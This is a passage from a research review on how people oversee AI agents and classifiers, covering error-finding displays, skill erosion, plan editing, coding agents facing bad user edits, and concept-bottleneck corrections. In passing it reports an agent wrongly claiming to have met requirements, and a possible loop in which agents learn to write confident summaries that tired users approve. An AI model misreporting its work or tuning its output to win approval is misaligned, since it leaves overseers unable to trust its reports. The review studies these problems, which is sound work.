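Here c is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old display and 230 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41 seconds by the standard deviation of about 62 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so this is a medium gain in speed. Across all answers, right and wrong, the gain was smaller (g = −0.29).

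Accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18), rising from 72.9% to 77.1%. The reported averages imply the counts in the first two rows below.

| | Old display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers recognized | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when recognizing a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

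Participants recognized the same number of errors with the new display as with the old one. The gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had doubted with the old display. People who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the new display (g = 0.85).

The green ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers made the display by hand from the agent's own account, so participants saw a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. A display that checked each requirement independently might work better, but it would need a second system capable of finding the errors itself.

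The study had only 12 participants, so all of these effects are uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are −1.54 to 0.12 for speed in finding errors, −0.52 to 0.94 for accuracy, and 0.01 to 1.88 for confidence after missing an error. The study therefore can't rule out an improvement in accuracy.

Participants recognized about 54% of wrong answers, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. The difference is unsurprising, because judging answers was the participants' only job. They spent about four minutes on each answer, and many used the web to redo the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

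### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it requires

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that these problems get worse with use. To catch an agent's mistake, a person has to understand the work and know what the agent is doing. Someone who delegates the work practises it less and loses track of its details. Better agents therefore leave people less prepared for when an agent fails, a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge called an "irony of automation" in 1983.

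Their starting point, that people need to know the subject to step in effectively, has some support. In Anthropic's study, a model rated each user's expertise in the task. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the model's ratings depended partly on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user.

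The evidence that using agents erodes this knowledge is much weaker. The most relevant research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is a 2025 study of doctors at several centres, which links exposure to AI during colonoscopies to a risk of losing skill. It is observational, so other changes at those centres could have contributed, and spotting abnormalities during an examination is quite different from supervising a coding agent. Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These were made while people were using the model, so they don't show that anyone later became worse at writing, let alone at checking an agent's work.

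Other evidence concerns attention rather than skill. Research from 1995 found that people who monitor automation can lose track of what is happening and struggle to take over. An expert who loses track may recover as soon as she catches up, without the practice needed to rebuild a lost skill. The fall in refusals during Anthropic's test sessions, if real, is also a short-term effect that a break might reverse.

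Studies show that developers take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. In one study that Passi co-wrote, experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is good evidence of weak oversight, but it doesn't show that the same developers used to review more carefully. Some of Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for a decline comes from personal accounts, and people who feel that their skills are slipping are probably more likely to write about it.

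They also describe a possible feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Their closest evidence is that people prefer and trust chatbots that too readily agree with them. They don't report a case where this loop has made an agent harder to oversee.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They also consider the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, and answer that explanations can increase misplaced trust. The third Microsoft study gives this answer some support, since its improved display made people more confident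 about errors they had missed.

Planting errors in agents' work would directly test the main claim. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this as a safeguard, and airport security already does something similar by inserting images of threats into baggage scans. An employer could plant errors every few months, at the same point in the working day, and see whether heavy users catch fewer of them over time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff as well as to improve oversight.

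## Editing an agent's plan before it runs

Editing a plan can stop a mistake before the agent acts on it, which may spare the user a dozen permission prompts later. But an edit can also break a plan that would have worked. In a study of the assistant that planned flights to Amsterdam, He and colleagues measured both effects.

### An experiment with six everyday requests

The results cover 248 people from an online recruitment platform. Each handled six requests, from setting an alarm to repaying a credit card, which the researchers had picked from an existing set of planning tasks for AI agents. Participants were split into four groups of 60 to 64, depending on whether they could edit the assistant's plans and whether they could supervise the execution by approving or changing each action. Those who couldn't supervise saw only the outcome. Participants earned five pence for every top-quality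 plan and every correct result.

The researchers graded plans from 1 to 5. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole request in full detail, and 2 if it covered the request but combined two actions in one main step, which the software could not carry out.

Three of the assistant's plans were perfect and three had a flaw. The currency plan combined buying euros and selling dollars in one step. The credit card plan had no step for looking up the full card number, although the user had given only the last five digits. The TV repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the available actions, which caused the automatic run to file the repair request twice.

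| Request | Plan quality as drafted | After editing (two groups) | Correct result: fully automatic | Edited plan only | Supervised execution only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
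| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing significantly improved the currency plan but significantly worsened the TV repair plan and all three plans that were already perfect. It significantly affected final results in only two tasks, raising success on the currency task and lowering it on the alarm task. Average success did not differ significantly between the four groups.

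### More plans spoiled than repaired

The paper's totals allow an estimate of the net effect of editing, though it doesn't report how many plans people fixed or spoiled. The 121 editors received 363 perfect plans and 363 flawed ones. Across all 248 participants, 717 plans were perfect when execution began. The 127 people who couldn't edit account for 381 of those, so the editors ended up with 336, 27 fewer than they started with.

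Editors therefore spoiled 27 more plans than they fully repaired. Since they saw equal numbers of flawed and perfect plans, they spoiled perfect plans at a higher rate than they fully repaired flawed ones. People who edit like this would improve a set of plans only if more than half of the plans were flawed to begin with.

A more exact figure takes some guesswork. About 14 editors got both currency transactions to go through, and that plan's average quality rose by about as much as 14 complete repairs would raise it. If nobody fully repaired the other two flawed plans, editors spoiled 41 perfect plans. That gives a damage rate of about 11%, a repair rate of about 4% and a break-even rate of about 75%. This count ignores partial improvements, but the average quality of the credit card and TV repair plans fell too, so partial improvements can't have outweighed the harm.

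The damage seems to have come from a few bad edits rather than many slight ones. In the group that edited the alarm plan and then let it run, average quality fell by 0.7 points and correct results fell by 20 percentage points. Both drops would make sense if one plan in five lost three or four points. The other editing group did much less damage to the same plan (average quality was 4.8, against 4.3), even though both groups had the same editing tools and differed only in what happened after editing. Much of that gap may be due to chance, so the 20-percentage-point drop is a rough estimate.

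The editing tools probably caused some of the problems. Participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. Deleting a step also deleted every sub-step beneath it, and some participants asked for an undo button. Participants also could not return to the plan once execution had begun. An interface that made mistakes easier to reverse might lower the damage rate even if participants did not get better at judging plans.

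### Why the flaws were hard to see

Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit, an average of 87% trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the perfect ones. The flawed plans had the same numbered steps and sub-steps as the others and covered most of the request. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. Someone who can't tell which plans need work will leave most flaws in place, and anything she changes is about as likely to have been right as wrong.

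The trust figures slightly understate how good participants' judgment was, because participants were predicting the outcome, while the researchers assessed their trust against the quality of the plan. The credit card plan scored only 3 for quality, but its fully automatic run gave the right result 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The plan for Japan scored 5, but its automatic run failed 94% of the time.

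Contrary to what He and colleagues expected, people who edited plans didn't judge them more accurately, and on the alarm task they judged them significantly less accurately. They also reported more mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and less confidence in the plans.

### Supervising the execution instead

Supervision helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was sound but the assistant tended to pick a route that didn't fit the request. Supervisors could see the choice and override it. Success rose from 6% to 23% among people with unedited plans and from 3% to 22% among those with edited ones, though more than three-quarters of supervisors still ended up with the wrong trip.

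He and colleagues conclude that supervising execution brings more consistent benefits than editing plans. The evidence for this is thin. With unedited plans, supervision barely changed the average success rate (54% without it and 53% with it), because the gain on the Japan task offset small losses on the others. The researchers' main test of supervision also excluded every case in which editing had lowered the plan's quality. That makes sense for isolating the effect of supervision, but it also removes the cases in which a supervisor would have had the most to correct.

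Editing a plan and supervising its execution may work better together. Among people who supervised, those who had also edited the plan did three points better on average, while among people who didn't supervise, editing lowered success by seven points. People who did both may have caught some of the errors they had introduced while editing. The differences aren't significant, though, and on the alarm task the supervisors' plans were already better before execution began.

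### How far the result carries

The study's exclusions probably lowered its estimate of the damage. The researchers excluded four people as outliers because each had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only the currency plan started out as low quality, so each of the four must have spoiled at least one perfect plan and may have spoiled all three. Including them would raise the estimated damage rate from 11% to between 12% and 14%. The researchers also excluded everyone who failed an attention check, though real users are not always attentive.

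The study may also understate the benefits of editing. Participants were carrying out someone else's request, and the assistant had already read everything they needed to know, so they had no knowledge of their own to add. The experiment therefore measured how well people find faults in a plan, not how well they use a plan to explain what they want. The tools were also simulated, so nobody would lose money if the dollars went unsold.

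The model, GPT-3.5-turbo, is now very old, and newer models draft far fewer faulty plans. He, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, where they had three models plan the same 200 questions. The third column of this table also shows how many times the damage rate the repair rate must exceed for editing to help. The last column applies the 11% damage rate estimated above.

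| Planner | Faulty plans | Good plans per faulty one | Good plans spoiled at 11% damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51 (and 16 unreadable) | 2.6 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 6.1 | 19 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 39 | 21 |

When GPT-5-mini writes the plans, an editor who repaired every faulty one would remove five faults but add about 21 by spoiling good plans. Her edits would reduce the total number of faults only if she spoiled fewer than one good plan in 39. Stronger planners than GPT-5-mini exist, and they would leave her fewer faults to remove, so she would have to spoil even fewer good plans.

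People may leave good plans alone more often once they learn that the planner is reliable, which would lower the damage rate. They may also give better agents harder jobs, so the share of faulty plans may fall more slowly in daily use than on a fixed set of questions. A plan without faults may still not be what the user wants. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, and many of those rejections are probably requests for something different. The break-even rule still applies when users edit plans for this reason, but only the user can say which plans were wrong at the start.

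### Right edits that the system mishandles

A plan can still fail after a person edits it correctly. In He and colleagues' study, 235 of the 717 perfect plans led to a wrong result. In about half of these failures, the assistant chose the right action but got a detail wrong. In nearly all the rest, it failed to produce a valid action. Most of the failures seem to have come from the task involving a trip to Japan. So an editor who turned a flawed plan into a perfect one could still expect a wrong result about a third of the time.

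An agent may not follow the plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) measured how closely coding agents followed the plan in their instructions. Compliance varied between agents and was 13% lower on average on a harder set of problems. Following the plan helped all the agents solve more problems.

Repairing a plan therefore requires the right edit and a system that carries it out. If a reviewer asks for the right change to half of the flawed plans, but the system carries out only 60% of those changes correctly, her repair rate is 30% instead of 50%. At a damage rate of 5%, that raises the break-even rate from about 9% to 14%, even though her edits are just as good.

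Researchers have to grade the edit as well as the final result to tell the two kinds of failure apart, so they need a record of what each person changed. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) records these changes by having people edit an AI agent's plan in a document with Track Changes on.

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, give examples of sensible edits that didn't work. They built AGDebugger, a tool for developers of AI agent teams. In the team they studied, a lead agent makes a plan and sends written instructions to other agents that browse the web, read files or write and run code. AGDebugger lets a developer go back to any message, rewrite it and rerun the work from that point.

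Eight people with experience of language models each spent 30 minutes on a task that the team consistently got wrong. They started with a list of the team's errors, which six other people had compiled. One task was to find how many at-bats the New York Yankee with the most walks had in the 1977 season.

The eight participants made 24 edits. In 14 they added more specific instructions, such as telling the browsing agent to sort a table by walks and read the top row. In five they simplified an instruction, and in the other five they changed the approach, for example by suggesting code instead of a web search. Only two participants reached the right answer. One had simplified an instruction and the other had changed the approach, and both had edited messages near the beginning of the run. With so few people this could be chance, but an early edit does have an advantage, because the agents have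 less earlier text that conflicts with it.

Some participants told the browsing agent to visit three websites and then report back. A human assistant could have done this, but the agent could perform only one action per instruction, which the participants didn't know. He and colleagues' plans had the same kind of hidden one-action limit. Participants also often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the agents' responses vary from run to run and an effect may appear only several messages later. One participant eventually typed in capitals that they did not want a summary of the whole page.

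The study can't show whether people damage good work, because every run had failed before anyone edited it. It mainly tests repair, and a 25% repair rate is low for experienced people who already had a list of what was wrong.

### How a small change breaks the rest of a plan

Plans are fragile because later steps use the results of earlier ones. In one question from He, Kim and colleagues' study, a man buys a trading card for $30,000 and pays $10,000 to have it graded. The card's value then rises by 210% of the purchase price, to $93,000. Subtracting the $40,000 he spent gives a profit of $53,000.

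Suppose the plan omits the grading fee and subtracts only the purchase price from the new value, which gives $63,000. The user notices this and inserts a step that adds the fee to the price, which correctly gives $40,000. But the last step still subtracts the purchase price instead of the new total, so the answer is still $63,000. Fixing the plan takes at least two changes, including one to a step that looked correct.

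AMBIPOM, the system He, Kim and colleagues built, draws the plan as a diagram of boxes and arrows. Each box is a job for one agent, and each arrow carries a result from one box to another. Users can rewire the diagram by hand or describe a change in words and have a language model revise the plan.

To test the model's part in this, the researchers took working plans, broke each in a known way and told the model how to fix it. The instruction was always correct, so any failure came from the system. They compared three methods. In the first, the model rewrote the whole plan. In the second, it saw and rewrote only the selected part, and had to keep that part's connections to the rest unchanged. In the third, it wrote a list of small edits, which the software applied in order. The researchers then ran the revised plans for 50 maths problems and checked the answers.

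| Change needed | Whole plan rewritten | Selected part rewritten | List of edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 27% |
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 91% |
| Give a step to a different agent | 86% | 80% | 86% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 37% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 17% |
| Average | 84% | 55% | 55% |

The three methods do about equally well when a change stays inside one step, but their results differ when it affects the arrows between steps. Much as in the trading card example, adding a step failed most of the time unless the model rewrote the whole plan. A model that sees only the selected part can't edit a later step to use the new result.

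Accuracy fell to 19% when the model could also change the connections, presumably because it was altering links to steps it hadn't been shown. When it was shown the full plan, accuracy rose to 66% if it had to keep the connections fixed and 51% if it could change them.

Lists of edits failed for a different reason. Each edit has to fit the plan as changed by the earlier edits, so one early mistake can make the rest wrong. The 55% also overstates how well this method worked, because it excludes the 53 of 250 lists that contained an edit the software couldn't apply. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 44%.

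The comparison is somewhat unfair to partial rewriting because instructions for the whole plan named the exact steps to change, while instructions for a selected part referred to them more vaguely. The answers also come only from the maths problems. But a smaller test on natural faults also favoured feedback on the whole plan. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, play the user and try to repair the 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced. The reported rates correspond to 20 correct answers after feedback on the whole plan and one after feedback on a selected part. Many of these plans had several interconnected defects, so there was often no single part to select.

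### What users prefer, and when they stop checking

Many users would rather avoid having the whole plan rewritten, even though that method did best in this test. One AMBIPOM user compared it to rolling dice and worried that it would blow up the plan. People in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) were reluctant to send an agent corrections because it might redo everything and break the spreadsheet. They felt more in control when they could edit a single step. *Plover* (2026), which describes an agent that operates apps through their screens, draws on six early users to recommend letting people change one step without regenerating the plan.

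The fear that a model will change steps it should leave alone is understandable but probably exaggerated for short plans. When AMBIPOM's model rewrote a whole plan, it altered at most about 3% of those steps. That share could be higher in longer plans, and users can't know which steps changed unless the software marks them. It would be sensible for users to reword single steps by hand and have the model rewrite the whole plan when a step has to be added or merged, with the software highlighting every difference.

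Thirteen people from one research lab tried AMBIPOM on eight questions each, starting from plans that could contain errors. For four questions, they could only edit by hand or rewrite the whole plan. For the other four, they could also have the model rewrite a selected part, or split and merge steps. They answered about 37 of 52 questions correctly with the basic tools and 33 of 52 with the full set. The difference is too small to mean much, but the extra tools didn't produce the improvement the researchers had predicted. People did find editing less mentally demanding with the extra tools.

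The researchers also saw participants check less over time. Early in a session, people redid calculations and inspected the result of each step, but later they tended to accept anything that looked plausible. Visits lasted 70 to 171 minutes in total, and the researchers attributed the change to fatigue. They didn't count the checks, so the size of the decline is unknown. Ten of the 13 participants normally reviewed the plan before running it, while the other three ran it early and used the failures to find where to look. Running a plan early saves effort when a failed run does no harm, but it wouldn't suit a plan that sends money or emails.

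Users' approval of a planning feature is weak evidence that it works. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tested a planning mode for spreadsheet agents with 24 people and found that it improved their view of working with the AI. The findings informed a feature in Microsoft Excel. AMBIPOM's users also liked its extra tools, but they got slightly fewer answers right with them.

### When the user's edit is wrong and the agent can tell

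The assistant in He and colleagues' study executed whatever plan it received, one step at a time. A more capable agent could notice that an edit conflicts with the original request and work around it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, tested this with coding agents, whose users often change the same files while the agent is working. Users made changes in 59% of the real coding sessions the team analysed.

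The researchers gave nine models 200 programming problems. When an agent reached the important part of the code, the software inserted a small change there, with a message attributing it to the user, up to three times per problem. Another AI model had written these changes to look plausible but conflict with the task. They averaged seven lines, and the researchers checked that the standard solution would fail if the change stayed in place.

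The bad edits lowered the share of problems solved by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. A model's score without edits didn't fully predict its loss. MiniMax M2.7 solved slightly more problems than GLM 5.1 without edits (76.5% against 72.7%), but it lost 13.8 points while GLM lost 4.3. Small edits that fitted the task changed the average by only 0.1 points across seven models, so interruption alone doesn't explain the losses.

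These losses are small considering that the user was wrong every time. After the bad edits, a model still usually solved about 84% of the problems it usually solved alone. If agents recovered from bad plan edits equally often, a person who spoiled 11% of good plans would spoil fewer than 2% of results. This estimate is rough because coding agents can run tests and reread the task, while an assistant that sees one line of a plan at a time can do neither. Still, it suggests that the damage rate depends on the agent as well as the editor, and that an agent should keep the original request in view while it carries out an edited plan.

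Recovery was less reliable on longer problems. On one set of 25, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell 10 points and GPT-5.5's fell 8, but with two runs per problem, those drops are only about five and four runs. Telling the agent about the edit didn't reliably help. Three of the four models that Tan and colleagues tested both ways did slightly worse with a message about the change than when the code changed silently.

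When bad edits turned a success into a failure, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end in 63% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the conflicting code in only 17% of its failures, and more often replaced it with its own incorrect fix.

An agent that resists bad edits may also resist good ones. In this test, every edit that conflicted with the task description was wrong, so the best policy was to overrule the user. But a real user may edit the code or the plan because she has changed her mind, and an agent that restores the original would then undo the only correct instruction it has. The harmless edits don't test for this, because none of them conflicted with the task. When an edit conflicts with the request, the agent often can't tell which one the user wants, and it would do better to ask her.

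## Correcting the features a model reasons from

Users can edit an agent's plan to change what it does next. Some image classifiers also let users correct the features the model has identified in a picture. For example, if a bird-identification model has labelled a black beak as yellow, the user can correct the colour and have the model predict the species again.

### From photograph to species

Most image classifiers go straight from pixels to an answer. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a feature detector estimates features that people can recognize, and a classifier computes the answer from those features alone. Earlier programs for recognizing faces and animals worked this way, but Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and studied what happens when someone corrects the features.

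The study used CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Its feature detector estimates 112 yes-or-no features, such as whether the wings are black or whether the beak has a certain shape. For each species, the classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the species with the highest total.

Suppose the photograph shows a black-billed cuckoo. With invented numbers and only four features, the calculation might look like this.

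| Feature | Model's estimate | After the edit | Weight for yellow-billed cuckoo | Weight for black-billed cuckoo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow beak | 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Black beak | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reddish wings | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Red ring around the eye | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

At first the yellow-billed cuckoo scores 1.8 (2 × 0.7 + 0.4) and the black-billed cuckoo 1.1. When the user changes the beak colour from yellow to black, the scores become 0.4 and 2.5, and the answer changes to the black-billed cuckoo, which is correct. The design is attractive because the user doesn't have to name the bird, and many people can see the colour of a beak but can't tell two cuckoos apart.

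Koh and colleagues also built a model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Correcting two of the features reduced the model's typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

### Corrections from an answer key

The researchers' software made those corrections by looking up the right values in the dataset, without a radiologist or birdwatcher. Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic because they had assumed that experts never misjudge a feature and that all birds of a species look alike. To clean up noisy labels, they had given every bird of a species the same features by majority vote. The "correct" features therefore described the species more than the bird in the photograph, and inserting enough of them comes close to telling the model the species.

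Most later papers also use an answer key. Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks*, describe it as a common assumption that people give correct values for any feature they can see. Several recent papers on medical imaging simulate the clinician in the same way:

- *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) replaces only the wrong features in cancer images. It measures AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The gain was 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper leaves tests with radiologists to future work.
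- *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports that correcting 18 features raised accuracy by 8.8 points, to 82.8%. Inserting wrong values on purpose made the diagnoses worse, so the model follows bad edits as well as good ones.
- *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* replaces every predicted feature of a skin lesion with its true value before a language model makes the diagnosis.

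*NeRD* (2026), another paper on skin lesions, edits only cases in which the diagnosis is already wrong, so its edits can't spoil a right one. A dermatologist, however, wouldn't know in advance which cases to leave alone. Accuracy rose from 80.76% to 85.82%, with an average of 2.26 corrections per case. The edits therefore fixed only about 26% of the wrong diagnoses, even though every inserted value was correct.

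Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, built a system that describes an image in words and then classifies the description. In a step they call a human intervention, software adds a phrase typical of the right class to the description before it is classified. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the system most often got wrong. A person would usually have to know the right class already to choose that phrase.

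### Correct edits that spoil right answers

Even edits taken from an answer key can make a model's results worse. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model lists an image's features and those that go with each possible label, then picks the label that matches best. For each test image, software raised the value of every feature marked as present in the answer key and ran the classification again. They did this for CUB and for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes.

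| Edit | ImageNet: errors fixed | ImageNet: right answers spoiled | ImageNet: accuracy | CUB: errors fixed | CUB: right answers spoiled | CUB: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 81.74% | – | – | 76.46% |
| Mild increase | 41.08% | 2.67% | 87.06% | 60.67% | 9.92% | 83.16% |
| Twice as large | 51.06% | 7.80% | 84.69% | 61.12% | 17.82% | 77.22% |
| Four times as large | 52.81% | 17.28% | 77.26% | 59.43% | 24.46% | 71.74% |
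| All values replaced by yes or no | 45.71% | 49.76% | 49.41% | 54.44% | 40.07% | 58.64% |

The error formula, p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d, reproduces the accuracy after the mild edits:

- ImageNet: 0.1826 × 0.5892 + 0.8174 × 0.0267 = 0.1294, or 87.06% correct
- CUB: 0.2354 × 0.3933 + 0.7646 × 0.0992 = 0.1684, or 83.16% correct

On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the mild edits fixed about 3,750 wrong answers and spoiled about 1,090 right ones. If the repair and damage rates stayed the same, the edits would lower the accuracy of any model with an error rate below 6.1% on ImageNet or 14.1% on CUB, the bird dataset. A bird model that was already 90% accurate would therefore get worse.

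Larger increases fixed few additional errors but turned many more right answers wrong. Replacing all the values did the most damage. Shi and colleagues explain that this discards the model's graded estimates and treats any feature missing from an incomplete list as absent. An interface that lets people tick "present" or "absent" therefore needs a sensible rule for how much each tick changes the model's value for that feature. The mild increase did best of the three sizes on these same images, so its results may be slightly overstated.

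Some of the edits were also wrong. An object-recognition program listed the features, and people who checked a sample found 90.7% of the listed features in the images. The program looked only for features associated with each image's true class, so the edits contained a hint about the answer. In a separate test on ImageNet, Shi and colleagues deleted every feature that the program hadn't looked for. This raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46% without adding any information about the picture. Much of the gain from the mild edits may therefore come from the hint, although a version of the model with different training gained nothing from the deletion.

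The meaning of the features still mattered. When the researchers shuffled the labels, so that the software raised the same number of features but the wrong ones, accuracy was 81.08% on the everyday photographs in ImageNet and 53.54% on the bird photographs in CUB. The wrong edits barely lowered accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it by 23 points on CUB, perhaps because bird species differ in only a few details.

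### How a true feature can lead to a wrong answer

Steinmann and colleagues give two reasons why a classifier can fail even when every feature is right. It may have learned a misleading link between a feature and an answer, or the features may not be enough to tell the answers apart.

Shi and colleagues found a misleading link in their model between the feature "a customer" and the label "barbershop". The link was part of the reason the model gave that label to some pictures of barber chairs. Correcting the feature would not have helped, because there may well have been a customer in the pictures. The model tied customers more closely to barbershops than to barber chairs, so the researchers made the two links equally strong. This corrected five answers in a sample of 100 and made two others wrong.

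Skirzyński and colleagues isolated the effect of missing features using drawings of imaginary robots. A robot's type depends partly on whether its feet are pointed or flat. The training pictures contained only six of the ten kinds of foot, and the model had one feature for each of the six. For a robot with a new kind of foot, the true value of all six features is "no", so the classifier can't tell whether the feet are pointed or flat. With every feature corrected, the model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

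A third problem is *leakage*, in which a feature's value carries information beyond what its name describes. A detector might give "black wings" a value of 0.9 for crows and 0.7 for blackbirds. The classifier can learn to use that difference, although both birds have black wings. A user who confirms the feature by setting it to 1 removes the difference.

Because of leakage, even perfect corrections can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. When Skirzyński and colleagues used another AI model to label the features for training, correcting every feature reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Accuracy fell by a similar amount when they rounded the model's own estimates to yes or no, which changed none of its answers about the features. The fall therefore came from losing the extra information in the unrounded estimates. They saw the same kind of drop on two real datasets.

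Koh and colleagues had noticed a mild form of this in 2020. They had trained one of their X-ray models with much more weight on the final grade than on accurate features, and its grades became slightly worse when it received the true feature values. Training the classifier on true features made corrections more effective but slightly lowered accuracy when nobody made any. A developer who expects few edits could reasonably choose the model that benefits less from them.

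### Editors who make mistakes

An imperfect editor may do better by making fewer changes. Skirzyński and colleagues' robot model was 84.5% accurate with a complete set of features and no edits. They then simulated an expert who is right about 80% of features. Accuracy rose to 88.6% when this expert could correct one feature per robot, but only to 86.6% with a limit of three and 86.0% with no limit. With perfect corrections, accuracy was about 92% in all three cases. The software offered the most influential features first, so later corrections could improve accuracy less but could still introduce errors.

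Real people are also unsure of what they see. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of this uncertainty. In the study, 89 people recruited online each described two birds using 28 groups of features, such as wing colour and tail shape. They picked the plausible options and dragged bars to show how likely each one was. If the photograph hid the bird's back, for example, they could divide the probability among several colours.

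The researchers then put these descriptions into bird models in place of the models' own estimates. Some descriptions turned a wrong answer into a right one and others did the reverse, though the paper doesn't report how many did each. Participants tended to overrate likely options and underrate unlikely ones, probably because it was easier to pick one or two colours than to rate them all. Training the models on uncertain labels reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Participants never saw the models' estimates, so the study tests human labels rather than the decision to overrule a model.

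### When people edit the features themselves

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (December 2025), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues report two experiments that they describe as the first human studies of concept bottleneck models in joint tasks. Participants could edit a working model using a slider for each feature. Moving a slider immediately updated the model's suggestion, and participants then gave their own answer.

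In one experiment, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin lesions, which were either melanomas or harmless growths. The model was right about seven of the ten. Half of the participants also saw maps of the image areas behind each feature. Seven of the 12 participants made a total of 93 edits, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. Those who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but the group was too small for this difference to be meaningful.

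The other experiment had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play blackjack. The researchers scored each move against a strategy guide, so luck didn't affect the scores. One model was about 99% accurate and the other about 81%. With each model, some participants saw only its suggested move, some also saw the features (such as the total of their cards), and some could edit those features.

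| What participants could see and do | Accuracy with the better model | Accuracy with the worse model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See the suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| See the features too | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Edit the features, but made no edits | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Edit the features, and did so | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Edit with image maps, but made no edits | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Edit with image maps, and did so | 83.4% | 86.6% |

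Seeing the features improved accuracy significantly, but editing them did not. Of the 52 participants who could edit, the 23 who did so outperformed the rest only when they had the worse model, which fits the idea that editing helps more when there are more errors to fix. But participants chose whether to edit, so the editors may have been more careful players.

Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 edits in the skin experiment and 160 of the 243 in Blackjack as adjustments, in which people moved a slider partway or more than once, often to see how the model would respond rather than to correct a feature. A damage rate calculated from a log of feature edits should therefore use the values people finally left in place. In most groups, edits made the features more accurate, but answers improved consistently only with the worse Blackjack model.

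In the skin experiment, the experts' diagnoses were right 78.3% of the time and matched the model's original suggestion 77.5% of the time. If each image had two possible diagnoses, the experts must have accepted roughly half of the model's wrong suggestions and rejected roughly a tenth of its right ones.

Furby and colleagues think editing helped the experts trust the model to the right degree. Experts agreed with the model on 81.8% of the images they didn't edit, well above its 70% accuracy, but they agreed with its original suggestion on only 65.6% of the images they edited. A simpler explanation is that people edit when they already disagree with the model.

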